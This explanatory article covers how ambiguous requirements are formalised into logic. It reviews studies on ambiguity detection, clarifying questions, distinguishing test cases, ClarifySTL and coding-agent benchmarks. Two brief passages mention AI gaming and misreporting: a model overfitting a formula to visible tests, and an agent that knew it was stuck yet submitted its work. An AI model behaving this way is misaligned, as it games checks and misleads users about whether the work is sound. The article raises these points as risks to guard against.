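Dai and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is none. Although the task is quite clear, only five of 30 translations by the model Qwen3.6-Flash were correct, and the largest group, eight translations, wrongly allowed −1 for every list. A program that treats each group as a reading would ask the user about meanings no English speaker would find in the task, and a program that takes a vote would choose the wrong formula.

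Vagueness also makes translations disagree. For "Robots must slow down near the playground", one translation may use 10 metres and another 20. The solver then returns a robot at 15 metres as a case where they differ, as it would for an ambiguity, though the speaker had neither number in mind. Software can catch many of these cases by replacing every number with a letter and comparing the formulas again. If they match, the town only has to choose a number.

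Mistakes are harder to filter out, because the same mistake can appear in more translations than a legitimate reading does. A person or another program has to check each group's formula against the sentence. For safety demands, it makes sense to accept a fair number of false alarms, since each one leads to an unnecessary question, while a missed ambiguity can put somebody in hospital.

### Translating through two languages

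If samples repeat one another's mistakes, the software can have the model write them under different conditions. Dai and colleagues' program does this by inventing two formal languages for each task. It collects some ordinary translations and cuts them into fragments, which become the languages' building blocks. From "if a child is near and the robot is moving, the robot is slow", one language might get the block "if … and …, the robot is slow", with two gaps to fill, and the other "if a child is near and the robot is moving, …", with one. A solver picks the cuts so that every collected formula has a different structure in each language. The model then translates the task separately into both languages, and the program accepts a formula only if the solver proves that the two versions agree.

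Dai and colleagues designed the method to find correct formulas, but in one case it uncovered an ambiguity. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a first word. (The rotations of "abc" are "bca" and "cab".) The task doesn't specify what to do if the second word is empty. Of 22 valid direct translations, a group of 13 gave "yes" for an empty word, a group of two gave "no", and the other seven each disagreed with all the rest. A vote would have chosen "yes", and the "no" group would have looked like another mistake. In one of the invented languages, eight of ten translations gave "no", while in the other all ten gave "yes".

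Either language alone would have suggested a near-consensus. Only the comparison showed that both answers were plausible and that someone had to decide how to treat the empty word. Dai and colleagues found the case while inspecting results by hand, so it shows that the method can expose an ambiguity, but not how often it does.

Comparing translations across two languages only partly avoids shared mistakes. On the HumanEval tasks, when two formulas were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time within ordinary logic and 22% of the time across the two languages. On a harder set of tasks, the rates were 10% and 6%. The method accepted a formula for only 30% of the HumanEval tasks and 9% of the harder ones. Voting accepted one for 73% and 49%, but it accepted many more wrong formulas. Because the formulas in both languages come from the same initial translations, a misreading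 shared by all of those translations can remain in both.

### Bracketing the meaning

Groups of formulas are often related, and *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses these relations to find out how much of a sentence is in dispute. One formula is stronger than another if it allows less, so 33 < T < 40 is stronger than 33 ≤ T ≤ 40. Their program draws an arrow from each stronger formula to each weaker one and searches the resulting graph in both directions, with a language model as judge.

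- **Downwards from the strongest formulas.** For a step from a strong formula u to a weaker v, the extra situations are those where v ∧ ¬u is true. The judge decides whether all of them comply with the sentence. If so, the search moves on to v. It ends at the weakest formulas that still guarantee what the sentence demands.
- **Upwards from the weakest formulas.** For a step from v to u, the judge decides whether the sentence guarantees v → u. The search ends at the strongest formulas that the sentence still implies.

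For the temperature, the extra situations between a and b are T = 33 and T = 40. If nothing in the context says whether the endpoints comply, the downward search stops at a and the upward search at b. What remains between them is

b ∧ ¬a ∧ C

or simply T = 33 ∨ T = 40. Acar and Goldweber call this formula the ambiguity residue. A score would tell the engineers only that the sentence is somewhat ambiguous, while the residue tells them what to ask about. Until they have an answer, they can hold the machine to a, which is safe on every reading considered, and anyone who relies on the machine should assume no more than b.

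One of the paper's examples concerns the word "all". An Amazon Web Services rule requires all methods in a certain part of a web service to have logging switched on. Four of the ten translations, the largest group, accepted a service with no methods. Another three required at least one method. The two groups differed only when there were no methods. AWS treats a service without any logging as a violation, so the most common translation was unsafe. The town could make the same mistake with "Every supervisor on duty must watch the crossing", which is true even when no supervisor is on duty.

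Acar and Goldweber tested 64 such rules. For 44 of them, all the translations agreed. For the other 20, an expert compared the chosen formulas with what AWS accepts in practice. Choosing the largest group gave an unsafe formula in five cases. The graph search gave none, although two of its formulas were stricter than necessary. The small steps seem to matter, because when the same model instead judged each whole formula against the sentence, it chose unsafe formulas in five cases and rejected every candidate in six more. In a larger test with 152 rules, the graph search made at least three unsafe choices. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, both wrote the formulas and judged the steps, so it could misread a rule the same way in both roles. The reported accuracy covers only the 20 disputed rules, so it leaves out any ambiguous rule for which all the translations shared a default reading.

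Bracketing works best when the readings can be ordered from strong to weak, but the readings of the residents' word "endanger" can't be. The no-collision and no-injury formulas each forbid something that the other allows, so neither is stronger. A formula that combines them is safe on both readings, but it would keep the robots in their depot. The town therefore can't use the cautious formula as a stopgap and has to ask the residents which reading they meant.

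### Giving the translators different backgrounds

All the samples in these methods draw on the same model's general knowledge, whereas human readers know different things. Nair and Anish give the example of a demand for "real-time" figures on a computer's performance. "Real-time" might mean every minute to an administrator, every millisecond to a software engineer and every day to a manager.

Their program imitates such readers. A language model first picks out terms that people could interpret differently and writes a question about each. If the requirements document answers the questions, the program passes the requirement as clear. Otherwise it looks for answers in three collections of Wikipedia articles that stand in for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. For a road weather system, the collections held 99, 5,385 and 31,774 pages. The program takes the three most relevant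 passages from each collection and measures how similar they are. If three passages, one from each collection, closely resemble one another, the program treats the readers as agreeing. If not, it flags the requirement.

Two transport experts had marked 76 of 288 requirements as ambiguous in this way, and the program matched their labels reasonably well. It missed the ambiguity in "detect data submission errors" because all three collections returned passages that were vague in much the same way. It also wrongly flagged an interface format that was defined in a document it didn't have. When the program proposed clearer wording, one model changed "measures of effectiveness" for a traffic system into measures of daylight, with light levels in lux. Adding more articles doesn't guarantee expertise, and similar passages can still disagree on the detail that matters.

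A solver would check more strictly whether the imagined readers agree. The town could have the model read different background material before each translation, then use the solver to compare the formulas instead of comparing the passages. After reading a dialysis manual, the model would presumably take "33 to 40 degrees" as Celsius, and after reading American advice on storing food, it would probably take it as Fahrenheit. If the list of variables lets a formula state the unit, the solver would then find this disagreement, which did not appear with five identical readers.

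## Turning a disagreement between formulas into a question people can answer

After a solver finds a case on which two translations disagree, someone still has to turn the disagreement into a question. "The red button must turn off the alarm" is a convenient example because its two main readings differ by a single G. The silencing formula allows the alarm to sound again later, while the disabling formula forbids this. There are at least four ways to ask a resident which reading is right.

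| Form of question | What the resident sees | What the resident has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you mean by 'turn off'?" | Notice that there is more than one meaning and describe the right one |
| Choice between paraphrases | "After someone presses the button, (a) the alarm stops but can sound again later, (b) it never sounds again, (c) neither" | Understand each description and imagine where it would lead |
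| Verdict on a case | "Someone presses the button because a robot is blaring at a parked van. An hour later, its brakes fail above a crossing. May the alarm sound?" | Picture one situation and judge it |
| Correction to a fragment | "turn off the alarm", next to F[0,1] G ¬Sounding(r) | Read the formula and see that the G makes the silence permanent |

### Open questions

An open question leaves room for readings that the software did not generate, but it relies on the resident noticing the ambiguity. Someone who only wants the noise to stop will probably answer "I want it off", which is just as ambiguous as the original demand. Saparina and Lapata add that open questions take several rounds and that errors carry over from one step to the next. Open questions can also be leading. "How long should the alarm stay off?" presupposes that the alarm stays off for some time, which all but rules out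 the silencing formula.

Language models can write good clarifying questions if someone first points out the problem. In *Demystifying Feature Requests*, K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025) studied users' feature requests for two apps, Mastodon and Signal. They marked defects by hand, either ambiguous passages or missing details, then gave each one to GPT-4o with an explanation of what was wrong. Two of the researchers judged the model's questions correct for 164 of the 167 defects in the test. Nobody sent the questions to the users who had made the requests, so it is unknown whether those users would have understood them.

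The researchers also interviewed seven developers who had contributed to Signal. The researchers' questions were mostly about particular words or missing details, while the developers started by asking why the requester wanted the feature and what problem they were trying to solve. One request was for a PDF viewer that would not connect to the Internet or do other "nasty things". Most of the developers noticed the vague phrase, as the researchers had, but four of them also wondered whether the feature suited Signal.

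Asking why the residents want a red button could be just as useful. If they say that robots blare at parked vans all night, the town may prefer to fix the false alarms, an option it would not have found by comparing the candidate formulas for the button.

### Options to choose from

A list of paraphrases saves the resident the work of finding the readings. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Socrates that writes such lists for people who want a computer program. In the paper's example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and supplies one edited photo as a sample. The sample also fits programs that leave unblurred whoever is smiling, whoever is blonde or whoever stands on the left.

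Socrates looks for a condition under which as many candidate programs as possible disagree. Here it describes an imaginary photo of three people: Alice, who is blonde and smiling but not on the left; a smiling person on the far left who isn't blonde; and a blonde person who isn't smiling. It then groups the programs by what they would do with this photo, merges the groups into at most four options of similar size, and asks who should stay unblurred. GPT-4o translates the question into English. No solver checks the translation, so a badly worded option could lead Alice to the wrong program.

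Eighteen computer science students answered multiple-choice questions from Socrates and questions from older systems, which gave them an input and asked for the correct output, such as a typed table or the right objects in a photo. The students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1% of the others. Both kinds took about the same time, except that typing tables took much longer.

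This is good evidence against making people construct answers, but weaker evidence against asking them for verdicts on cases, because a yes-or-no verdict needs no typing and Socrates itself describes a concrete scene. Also, all the participants could program, and residents might do worse with either kind of question.

The wording of the options can decide the answer. "The alarm never sounds again" and "the robot can never warn anyone again" describe the same formula, but fewer people will choose the second. A list can also omit what the resident wants. A resident who wants ten minutes of quiet, like that provided by a smoke alarm's hush button, may settle for whichever option seems closest. Saparina and Lapata expect the best format to combine a list with space for a free answer, though they consider which format users prefer an open question.

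### Verdicts on cases

Judging a specific case is easiest for the resident, who doesn't need to know that there are two formulas or what "permanently" would imply in practice. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) used language models to generate edge cases for people to label, as well as open questions. But a case contains details that the formulas ignore. Suppose the alarm sounds again an hour later, either because a leaf has blown onto a sensor or because the brakes have failed. The two cases distinguish the silencing formula from the disabling formula equally well, but many residents would allow the alarm for the brakes and forbid it for the leaf.

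If people answer differently about the brakes and the leaf, neither formula is what they want, and the software needs a new one that includes the reason for the alarm. A program that asked only about the brakes would choose the silencing formula, and one that asked only about the leaf would choose the disabling formula, so it is worth asking about the same disagreement twice, with different details.

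"May the alarm sound?" also differs from "Should the alarm sound?" The silencing formula permits an alarm when the brakes fail but doesn't require one. A resident who answers yes to the "should" question has made a new demand that choosing the silencing formula doesn't satisfy.

### Corrections to the formula

Some earlier tools asked users to correct the translation itself. In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a language model breaks a sentence into phrases and shows the piece of formula it has assigned to each. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again. One test sentence required b to hold "in the next two steps" whenever a holds. Its writer meant that b must hold immediately or one step later, but the program's formula required b to hold exactly two steps later. Correcting that one phrase repaired the whole formula.

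Five experts in the field supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. The program translated 16 correctly on the first attempt and 31 after at most three rounds of edits. Cosler and colleagues knew both the logic and the intended formulas, so this shows that experts can conveniently repair translations by editing fragments.

Most residents could not judge the formulas by reading them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes an experiment in which 62 people, only some of whom knew formal methods, read sets of formulas for a player in a game of capture the flag and judged whether the formulas would keep the player out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. A resident who can't read the fragment about the alarm has no real alternative to accepting it, so the software's first guess will usually stand.

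### Choosing the most informative question

When there are more than two readings, some questions narrow them down faster than others. Suppose the software has found four readings of the sentence about the button and estimates how likely each one is:

- The button silences the current alarm only (0.4).
- It also keeps the alarm off for the next ten minutes (0.3).
- It keeps the alarm off until the robot is next back at the depot (0.2).
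- It keeps the alarm off for good (0.1).

Information theory measures the uncertainty in such a list in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If the readings have probabilities p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

For the button, H is 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.85 bits. A question's information gain is the average amount by which its answer reduces H. If each reading implies a definite answer, the gain equals the uncertainty about the answer, so the same formula gives the gain when applied to the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

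The software can ask whether the alarm may sound again at various times after somebody has pressed the button.

| When the alarm would sound again | Readings that allow it | Probability of "yes" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes later, on the same trip | Current alarm only | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| An hour later, on the same trip | Current alarm only; ten minutes | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
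| The next day, after a night at the depot | All except "for good" | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |

The question about the next day is the least informative because the software can already predict the answer fairly well. The software needs an average of 2.4 questions if it starts with that one, but 1.9 if it starts with the question about five minutes, then asks about an hour and the next day only when necessary.

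A perfectly balanced question would gain one bit, but here it would have to separate the first and last readings (0.4 + 0.1) from the middle two. No case can do this, because anything the strictest reading, "for good", allows, the others allow too, and anything the most lenient, "current alarm only", forbids, the others forbid too. A question in words could do it: "Should there be a limited period, after the alarm has fallen silent, during which it cannot sound?" But this gains only 0.03 bits more than the question about five minutes and is much harder to follow.

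Clarity matters more than such small gains, because the calculation assumes that people answer correctly. If they get a balanced yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, their answer provides only 0.53 bits. Barnaby and colleagues therefore subtract a complexity penalty from a question's score, based for example on the number of conditions it contains. Asking a resident to choose among all four readings could gain the full 1.85 bits at once, but only if the resident reads and understands four similar descriptions.

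The probabilities are also uncertain. If the software estimates them by counting its translations, a repeated mistake can get too much weight. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) concludes that when we don't know which solutions are more likely, the best question divides them into equal parts. On that view, the software should begin with the question about an hour, which leaves two readings whatever the answer is. Barnaby and colleagues also count candidates instead of weighing them. They look for the question that eliminates the largest share in the worst case.

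In the 2025 paper, a model first produces a sample of solutions, and a program then scores each possible question by how well it divides them. The paper's reason for not simply asking the model for the best question is a suspicion that models are worse at asking clarifying questions than at solving problems, perhaps because their training data contain few such questions.

### Generating a whole set of cases

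Asking one question at a time requires the respondent to stay available, since each question depends on the previous answer. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, instead generate a complete set of cases in advance, so that an engineer can hand them all to someone who knows the field. For any two candidate formulas, the set contains at least one case that one formula allows and the other forbids.

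With N candidates, the smallest such set has at least log₂ N cases, because k yes-or-no verdicts have only 2ᵏ possible combinations. It never needs more than N − 1, because each new case can split at least one group of candidates that were still together. Two cases are enough for the four readings of the button:

- The alarm sounds an hour after the press, on the same trip.
- The robot returns to the depot five minutes after the press, and the alarm sounds there two minutes later.

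"Current alarm only" allows both the alarm an hour later and the one at the depot, while "for good" forbids both. "Ten minutes" allows only the alarm an hour later, and "until the depot" allows only the one at the depot.

With a minimal set like this, every possible pair of verdicts matches one of the four readings, so the software can't detect a mistaken verdict or a resident who wants something outside those readings. The three cases in the table of information gains can reveal some of these problems. If a resident allows the alarm after five minutes but forbids it after an hour, the verdicts fit none of the readings, so either the resident made a mistake or the software's list of readings is incomplete.

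Cunha and Macedo tested their method on 28 requirements from student exercises in Alloy, a specification language. The candidates for each requirement were the correct formula and the wrong ones that students submitted most often. With 28 candidates per requirement, the faster of their two algorithms produced a median of 14 cases. The other guarantees the smallest possible set, typically about half the size, but it failed to finish within a minute more often as the number of candidates grew. Cunha and Macedo believe judging 14 cases is much easier than judging 28 formulas, which is plausible, but they did not test this on people. Their prototype also can't handle temporal logic yet, so it could not produce the cases about the button.

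Monty, the system presented in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), uses distinguishing cases to choose between two formulas for a programmer's statement about a piece of code. It translates the statement several times and discards translations that don't seem to match it. From the rest, it keeps the best one that the code satisfies in tests and the best one that the code violates. If both exist, it looks for a case where the two give different results. For example, a programmer might state that an item inserted into a list will then be at the chosen position. The two formulas for this statement differ only when the inserted item is "null", a special value that stands for nothing.

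In the experiments, a program that had the correct formula answered in place of the programmer, but it was rarely needed. With one of the two main models, only 15 of the 541 tasks reached this step with a correct formula among the two candidates, and Monty then chose the correct one in 13. These numbers are too small to show how well the questions work. The experiments also did not test whether people would misunderstand a case, be influenced by irrelevant details or have no opinion.

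### ClarifySTL

*ClarifySTL* covers the whole process of turning an unclear sentence into a formula, and people answered its clarifying questions. Its formulas are in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as speed change over time.

1. A language model trained for the purpose checks the sentence for missing times, numbers and logical connections. (The paper calls these "vagueness", although most of them are missing details.)
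2. If the detector finds a gap, GPT-4o asks the user about it and a model rewrites the sentence to include the answer. This repeats until the detector finds no more gaps.
3. Another detector checks whether the sentence is ambiguous, either because a word like "it" could refer to several signals or because the whole sentence has several readings.
4. If so, GPT-4o translates the sentence into several formulas and translates each of them back into English with fixed wording. It compares these descriptions with the original sentence, asks the user about the point where they diverge, and rewrites the sentence. This also repeats until the detector is satisfied.
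5. A model translates the final sentence into a formula.

Translating the formulas back into English improved the questions. Three graduate students with experience of the logic judged that 94.6% of GPT-4o's questions identified the real ambiguity, up from 67.1% when it compared the formulas directly. However, annotators found that about 5% of the English descriptions did not match their formulas, which could hide a real disagreement or create a false one. The town could use a solver to find the disagreements and back-translation only to put them into words.

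The researchers built a collection of 9,200 items to train and test the detectors, with 6,000 for vagueness and 3,200 for ambiguity. GPT-4o made the defective sentences by altering clear ones, such as by replacing "speed exceeds 50" with "speed is high" or the name of a signal with "it". The detectors' average accuracy was 90.9%. On the same collection, three computer science students with basic training in the logic were right 79% of the time about vagueness and 72% about ambiguity. General-purpose models scored between 43% and 68%.

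The detectors had a large advantage in this comparison because they had been trained on thousands of sentences that GPT-4o had damaged in the same ways. The other test sentences came from two collections that are largely machine-made. Residents leave things out in less regular ways, so the detectors could be much less accurate on their demands.

The paper reports that ClarifySTL clarified 93.8% of defective requirements, but the respondents were ten graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of the logic. Such people know why it matters when an interval begins. They were also clarifying sentences they had not written. Even among these experts, different respondents' answers about the same sentence led to matching formulas only 87.2% of the time.

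On the two collections, ClarifySTL's translation accuracy was 67.1% and 70.7%, or 14.3 and 13.5 percentage points above the best earlier system (the abstract gives slightly smaller gains). These gains also need some care, because the score is the share of symbols that match the reference formula, position by position. By this measure, x < 0.5 and x > 0.5 are nearly the same, although their meanings are almost opposite. "Stuck(r) ∧ Lit(r)" and "Lit(r) ∧ Stuck(r)" mean the same thing but differ in two places.

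Another test comes closer to measuring meaning. The researchers generated traces, which are records of how the signals change over time, and checked whether each formula gave the same verdict as its reference. The verdicts matched on 82.7% and 84.9% of the traces, about 12 percentage points more than with the earlier system, but roughly one trace in six still got the wrong verdict.

### Thirty seconds from when?

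The paper's own worked example contains such an error. Its requirement covers the period from 10 to 150 seconds. If signal x1 exceeds 0.2 in that period, signal x2 must decrease for "the next 30 seconds". ClarifySTL asks by how much x2 should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user answers that they start the first time x1 exceeds 0.2. The clarified sentence contains both answers, but the final formula is

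F[10,150] (x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x2 < 0.5)

The interval in G[0,30] starts at time zero, the moment at which the verifier evaluates the whole formula. The formula therefore requires x2 to be below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the run, even if x1 doesn't rise until much later. For the interval to start when x1 rises, G[0,30] would have to be within the scope of the operator that picks out the moment of the rise.

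Suppose x1 measures how much a delivery robot's wheels slip and x2 is its speed in metres per second. On an icy pavement, x1 starts at 0.1, jumps to 0.3 after 100 seconds and stays there.

| Robot | Speed before 100 seconds | Speed from 100 seconds on | Clarified sentence | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up as it skids | 0.4 | 0.9 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Slows down as it skids | 0.9 | 0.4 | Satisfied | Violated |

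The formula gives the wrong result for both robots. It rejects the one that brakes, and it accepts the one that accelerates on ice because that robot drove slowly during the first 30 seconds, when its wheels had good grip.

The formula also doesn't match the user's other answer. A signal that falls from 5 to 4.5 has decreased by 0.5, but it isn't below 0.5. In the table, the robot that brakes meets both conditions, so only the timing causes the wrong verdict.

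Moving G[0,30] inside the operator for the 10–150 second period repairs the timing:

G[10,150] (x1 > 0.2 → G[0,30] (x2 < 0.5))

Now the 30 seconds start whenever x1 is above 0.2, and the formula classifies both robots correctly. It is slightly stricter than the clarified sentence because it restarts the 30 seconds at every moment of slipping, not only the first.

ClarifySTL had asked a sensible question about the timing, and the rewritten sentence correctly reproduced the user's clear answer. The mistake came in the last translation, after the questions had ended. If the software had then described the robot that speeds up on ice and asked whether that was allowed, the user could have caught the error without reading the formula.

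## Whether the answers reach the formula

ClarifySTL's user said clearly when the 30 seconds should begin, but they began at a different moment in the final formula. The system had rewritten the sentence to include the answer and then had a model translate the whole sentence again. At least two other ways of using an answer offer some protection against a mistake in the last translation.

### Rewriting, discarding and testing

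Suppose the software has a candidate formula for each of the four readings of the red button: it silences only the current alarm, or it keeps the alarm off for ten minutes, until the next stop at the depot, or for good. The software asks a resident whether the alarm may start beeping again five minutes after the press, on the same trip, and the resident says no. It then asks whether the alarm may start again an hour after the press, still on the same trip, and the resident says yes. Only the ten-minute reading fits both answers.

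The software can now rewrite the demand as "When somebody presses the red button, the alarm must stop within a second and then stay off for ten minutes" and have a model translate it. The correct formula is

G (Pressed(r) → F[0,1] G[0,600] ¬Sounding(r))

Within a second of any press, a silence begins that lasts 600 seconds. But the model might swap the two time symbols:

G (Pressed(r) → G[0,600] F[0,1] ¬Sounding(r))

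The new formula only requires that, throughout the ten minutes after a press, a silent moment always comes within a second. An alarm that alternates half a second of beeping with half a second of silence satisfies it, so the robot can go on beeping as if nobody had pressed the button. The formula therefore omits the resident's "no", which the new sentence includes.

Discarding candidates avoids this step, because no model has to translate anything after the resident has answered. The software checks the four existing candidates against the two verdicts and deletes any that conflict with either, which leaves the ten-minute formula. This works only if the right formula is on the list. If the answers eliminate every candidate, the software has to generate new ones, and these may conflict with the earlier answers unless it has stored them.

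Storing the answers turns each one into a test. The software records the case as a sequence of events, together with the resident's verdict, and every later formula has to give the same verdict on that case. The swapped formula allows the beeping at five minutes, which the resident forbade, so it fails. The test still applies a year later, when the engineers add an exception for fires or switch to a different model.

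A test catches only the mistakes that its case exposes. If the recorded alarm is a continuous five-second tone instead of a series of beeps, the swapped formula also forbids it and so passes the test. A model that can see the tests might also write a formula that fits only those tests, for example by banning the alarm at exactly 300 seconds after a press. Engineers can make this harder by hiding some of the cases from the model. They can also use a solver to compare the formulas that pass and turn any remaining difference into another clarifying question.

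The three methods work well together. Residents can read a rewritten sentence more easily than a long list of cases, and the tests can check any formula a model produces from it.

### The 189 Lean tasks

In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) measured whether answers improve a formula when the software uses them by rewriting. Their 189 tasks come from Verina, a benchmark in which a model turns a short description of a program into a specification in Lean, a language whose statements a computer can check. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output.

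In the baseline, a model translated the description directly. In the other runs, an agent first listed what the description left open, asked at most three or at most ten questions, and wrote a fuller description for the model to translate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and also played the developer who answered them. The simulated developer's prompt contained the reference specification, a correct program and test inputs. The developer could reply in up to three sentences of English but could not include Lean code.

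A specification passed if it was valid Lean and Verina's checks found it neither too permissive nor too strict. The brackets in the table give 95% intervals for the change from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | At most three questions | At most ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% (0.0 to +12.7) | 65.6% (0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% (−0.5 to +10.1) | 64.6% (−1.1 to +10.6) |
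| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% (−5.8 to +6.9) | 60.3% (−10.6 to +4.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% (−10.1 to +4.8) | 56.1% (−12.2 to +3.7) |

None of the eight changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though both GPT-5.6 results come close. The totals also don't show how many tasks changed in each direction. With GPT-5.6 and at most three questions, 24 tasks went from failing to passing and 12 went the other way. With Sonnet 4.6 and at most ten, 26 improved and 34 got worse, so nearly a third of the tasks changed. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each model wrote only one specification per task in each condition. The intervals don't include the variation between repeated attempts.

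Most of the losses were in the postconditions. In the Sonnet 4.6 runs with at most three questions, 13 fewer postconditions passed the check for wrong outputs and 7 fewer passed the check for right outputs. With at most ten questions, the drops were 19 and 15. Claude Sonnet 5 had similar but smaller losses with at most ten questions, and its pass rate on the 81 harder tasks dropped from 51.9% to 39.5%. The GPT-5.6 and Gemini runs had small gains on both checks.

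Part of Sonnet 4.6's problem was that it wrote valid Lean for fewer tasks with questions (147 and 145 in the two runs) than without them (162). Among the valid specifications, the share that passed rose from 70% without questions to 74% and 73% with them. The answers may have improved the content while the longer descriptions made the Lean harder to write. This is only weak evidence, because the valid specifications cover a different set of tasks in each run.

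Some of the gains clearly came from fixing errors. For a program that averages two whole numbers, GPT-5.6's original specification accepted 1 as the average of 1 and 0, although whole-number division gives 0. After the questions, the specification required the exact result. In other cases, the new wording may only have been easier to check. For a program that finds the longest shared beginning of two texts, Gemini's specification written without questions failed no check outright, but the checker could not decide six checks, and undecided checks count as failures. The specification written after the questions passed every check.

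That conversation would also have gone badly with a resident. The agent asked how many conditions the postcondition should have and what they were. The simulated developer listed five, which match the final formula almost clause by clause. The developer had the reference in its prompt, so it could describe the right formula in English without breaking the ban on Lean code.

The design does not separate several possible causes of the results. Each pipeline generated its own conversations, so GPT-5.6 may have done better than Sonnet 4.6 because it received better descriptions, or because it translated them better. The agent decided when to stop and asked about seven questions on average when it could ask ten, so the last two columns do not isolate the effect of a longer conversation. The design also lacked a comparison with a fixed list of generic questions, which would have shown whether the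 agent's choice of questions mattered. In no run did the agent rewrite the description without asking anything, so rewriting alone may account for some of the gains and losses.

The experiment also didn't turn the answers into tests. Allaham and colleagues describe a complementary system, VeriSpecGen, which writes a Lean specification first, runs tests aimed at each requirement, and repairs the clauses that fail. Combining the two approaches would show whether tests can recover answers lost in rewriting.

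### Answers and finished software

Tests of coding agents address the same question on a larger scale. They evaluate ordinary programs instead of formulas, but here too researchers can run the result and check whether it does what the user wanted.

The earliest of these results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of software problems, then let agents question a simulated user who had the full reports. When the prompt required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) solved 54% as many. Without that requirement, the models hardly ever asked. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, was told, and then searched the code for them anyway.

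Agents that can choose when to ask often fail to notice what information they lack. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks with three to five gaps or contradictions each, many of which appear only after the agent has started work. Of the four models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of both kinds when it had to ask. The table shows the share it solved in at least one of three attempts.

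| Task | All information supplied | Agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The paper's text gives 38% and 12% for the best model when it has to ask. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

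*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating failure to ask from failure to use the answer. Its agents build a whole piece of software from a vague request and may ask up to 16 questions. GPT-5.5 obtained 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 obtained 69.6%, but their software passed only 37.2% and 38.2% of the tests. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, the researchers removed the need to ask by attaching every available answer to the request. Even with those answers, four of the six models did worse than when they worked from a single, coherent requirements document.

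This result favours rewriting, since models seem to use a coherent text more easily than a list of separate answers. Another experiment on the same 50 projects favours tests. When the model GLM-5.1 had to ask for example cases, each with an input and the correct output, its software passed 37.4% of the tests. When Peng and colleagues placed the examples in its workspace as files, its software passed 61.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the files, because the examples count towards the score and an agent that has to ask may never see all of them. But the gap is large, and an agent can rerun a file of examples after every change, which it can't do with a remark from earlier in the conversation.

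Asking more questions does not reliably produce a better document either. In *Turning Intent into Specifications*, Wang, Han and colleagues had agents write specifications for 50 software projects and let them ask simulated users up to ten questions. Claude Code and Cursor usually asked as many as they were allowed, but the extra questions brought limited benefit and sometimes made the specification worse. Language models graded the specifications and nobody built the software, so the study doesn't show how much the differences would have mattered in use.

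### Simulated users and real ones

In all of these experiments, a program simulated the user. It had the right answer in its prompt or records, or at least a fixed set of preferences, and it did not get tired. A real resident may have no opinion about the alarm until asked, may change that opinion after hearing about failed brakes, and may start clicking "yes" after the sixth question just to finish.

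In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shop tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Simulated users tended to give complete details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

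Making a simulated user more lifelike is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The people in that study were also playing a role. The researchers had told them what to ask for, so they knew what they wanted much better than a resident who has never thought about alarms. The gap could therefore be wider for safety demands, although nobody has measured this.

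The error can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in which simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than the largest gain in the Lean study. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a town that tested its questions on simulated residents could miss problems that some real residents would have.

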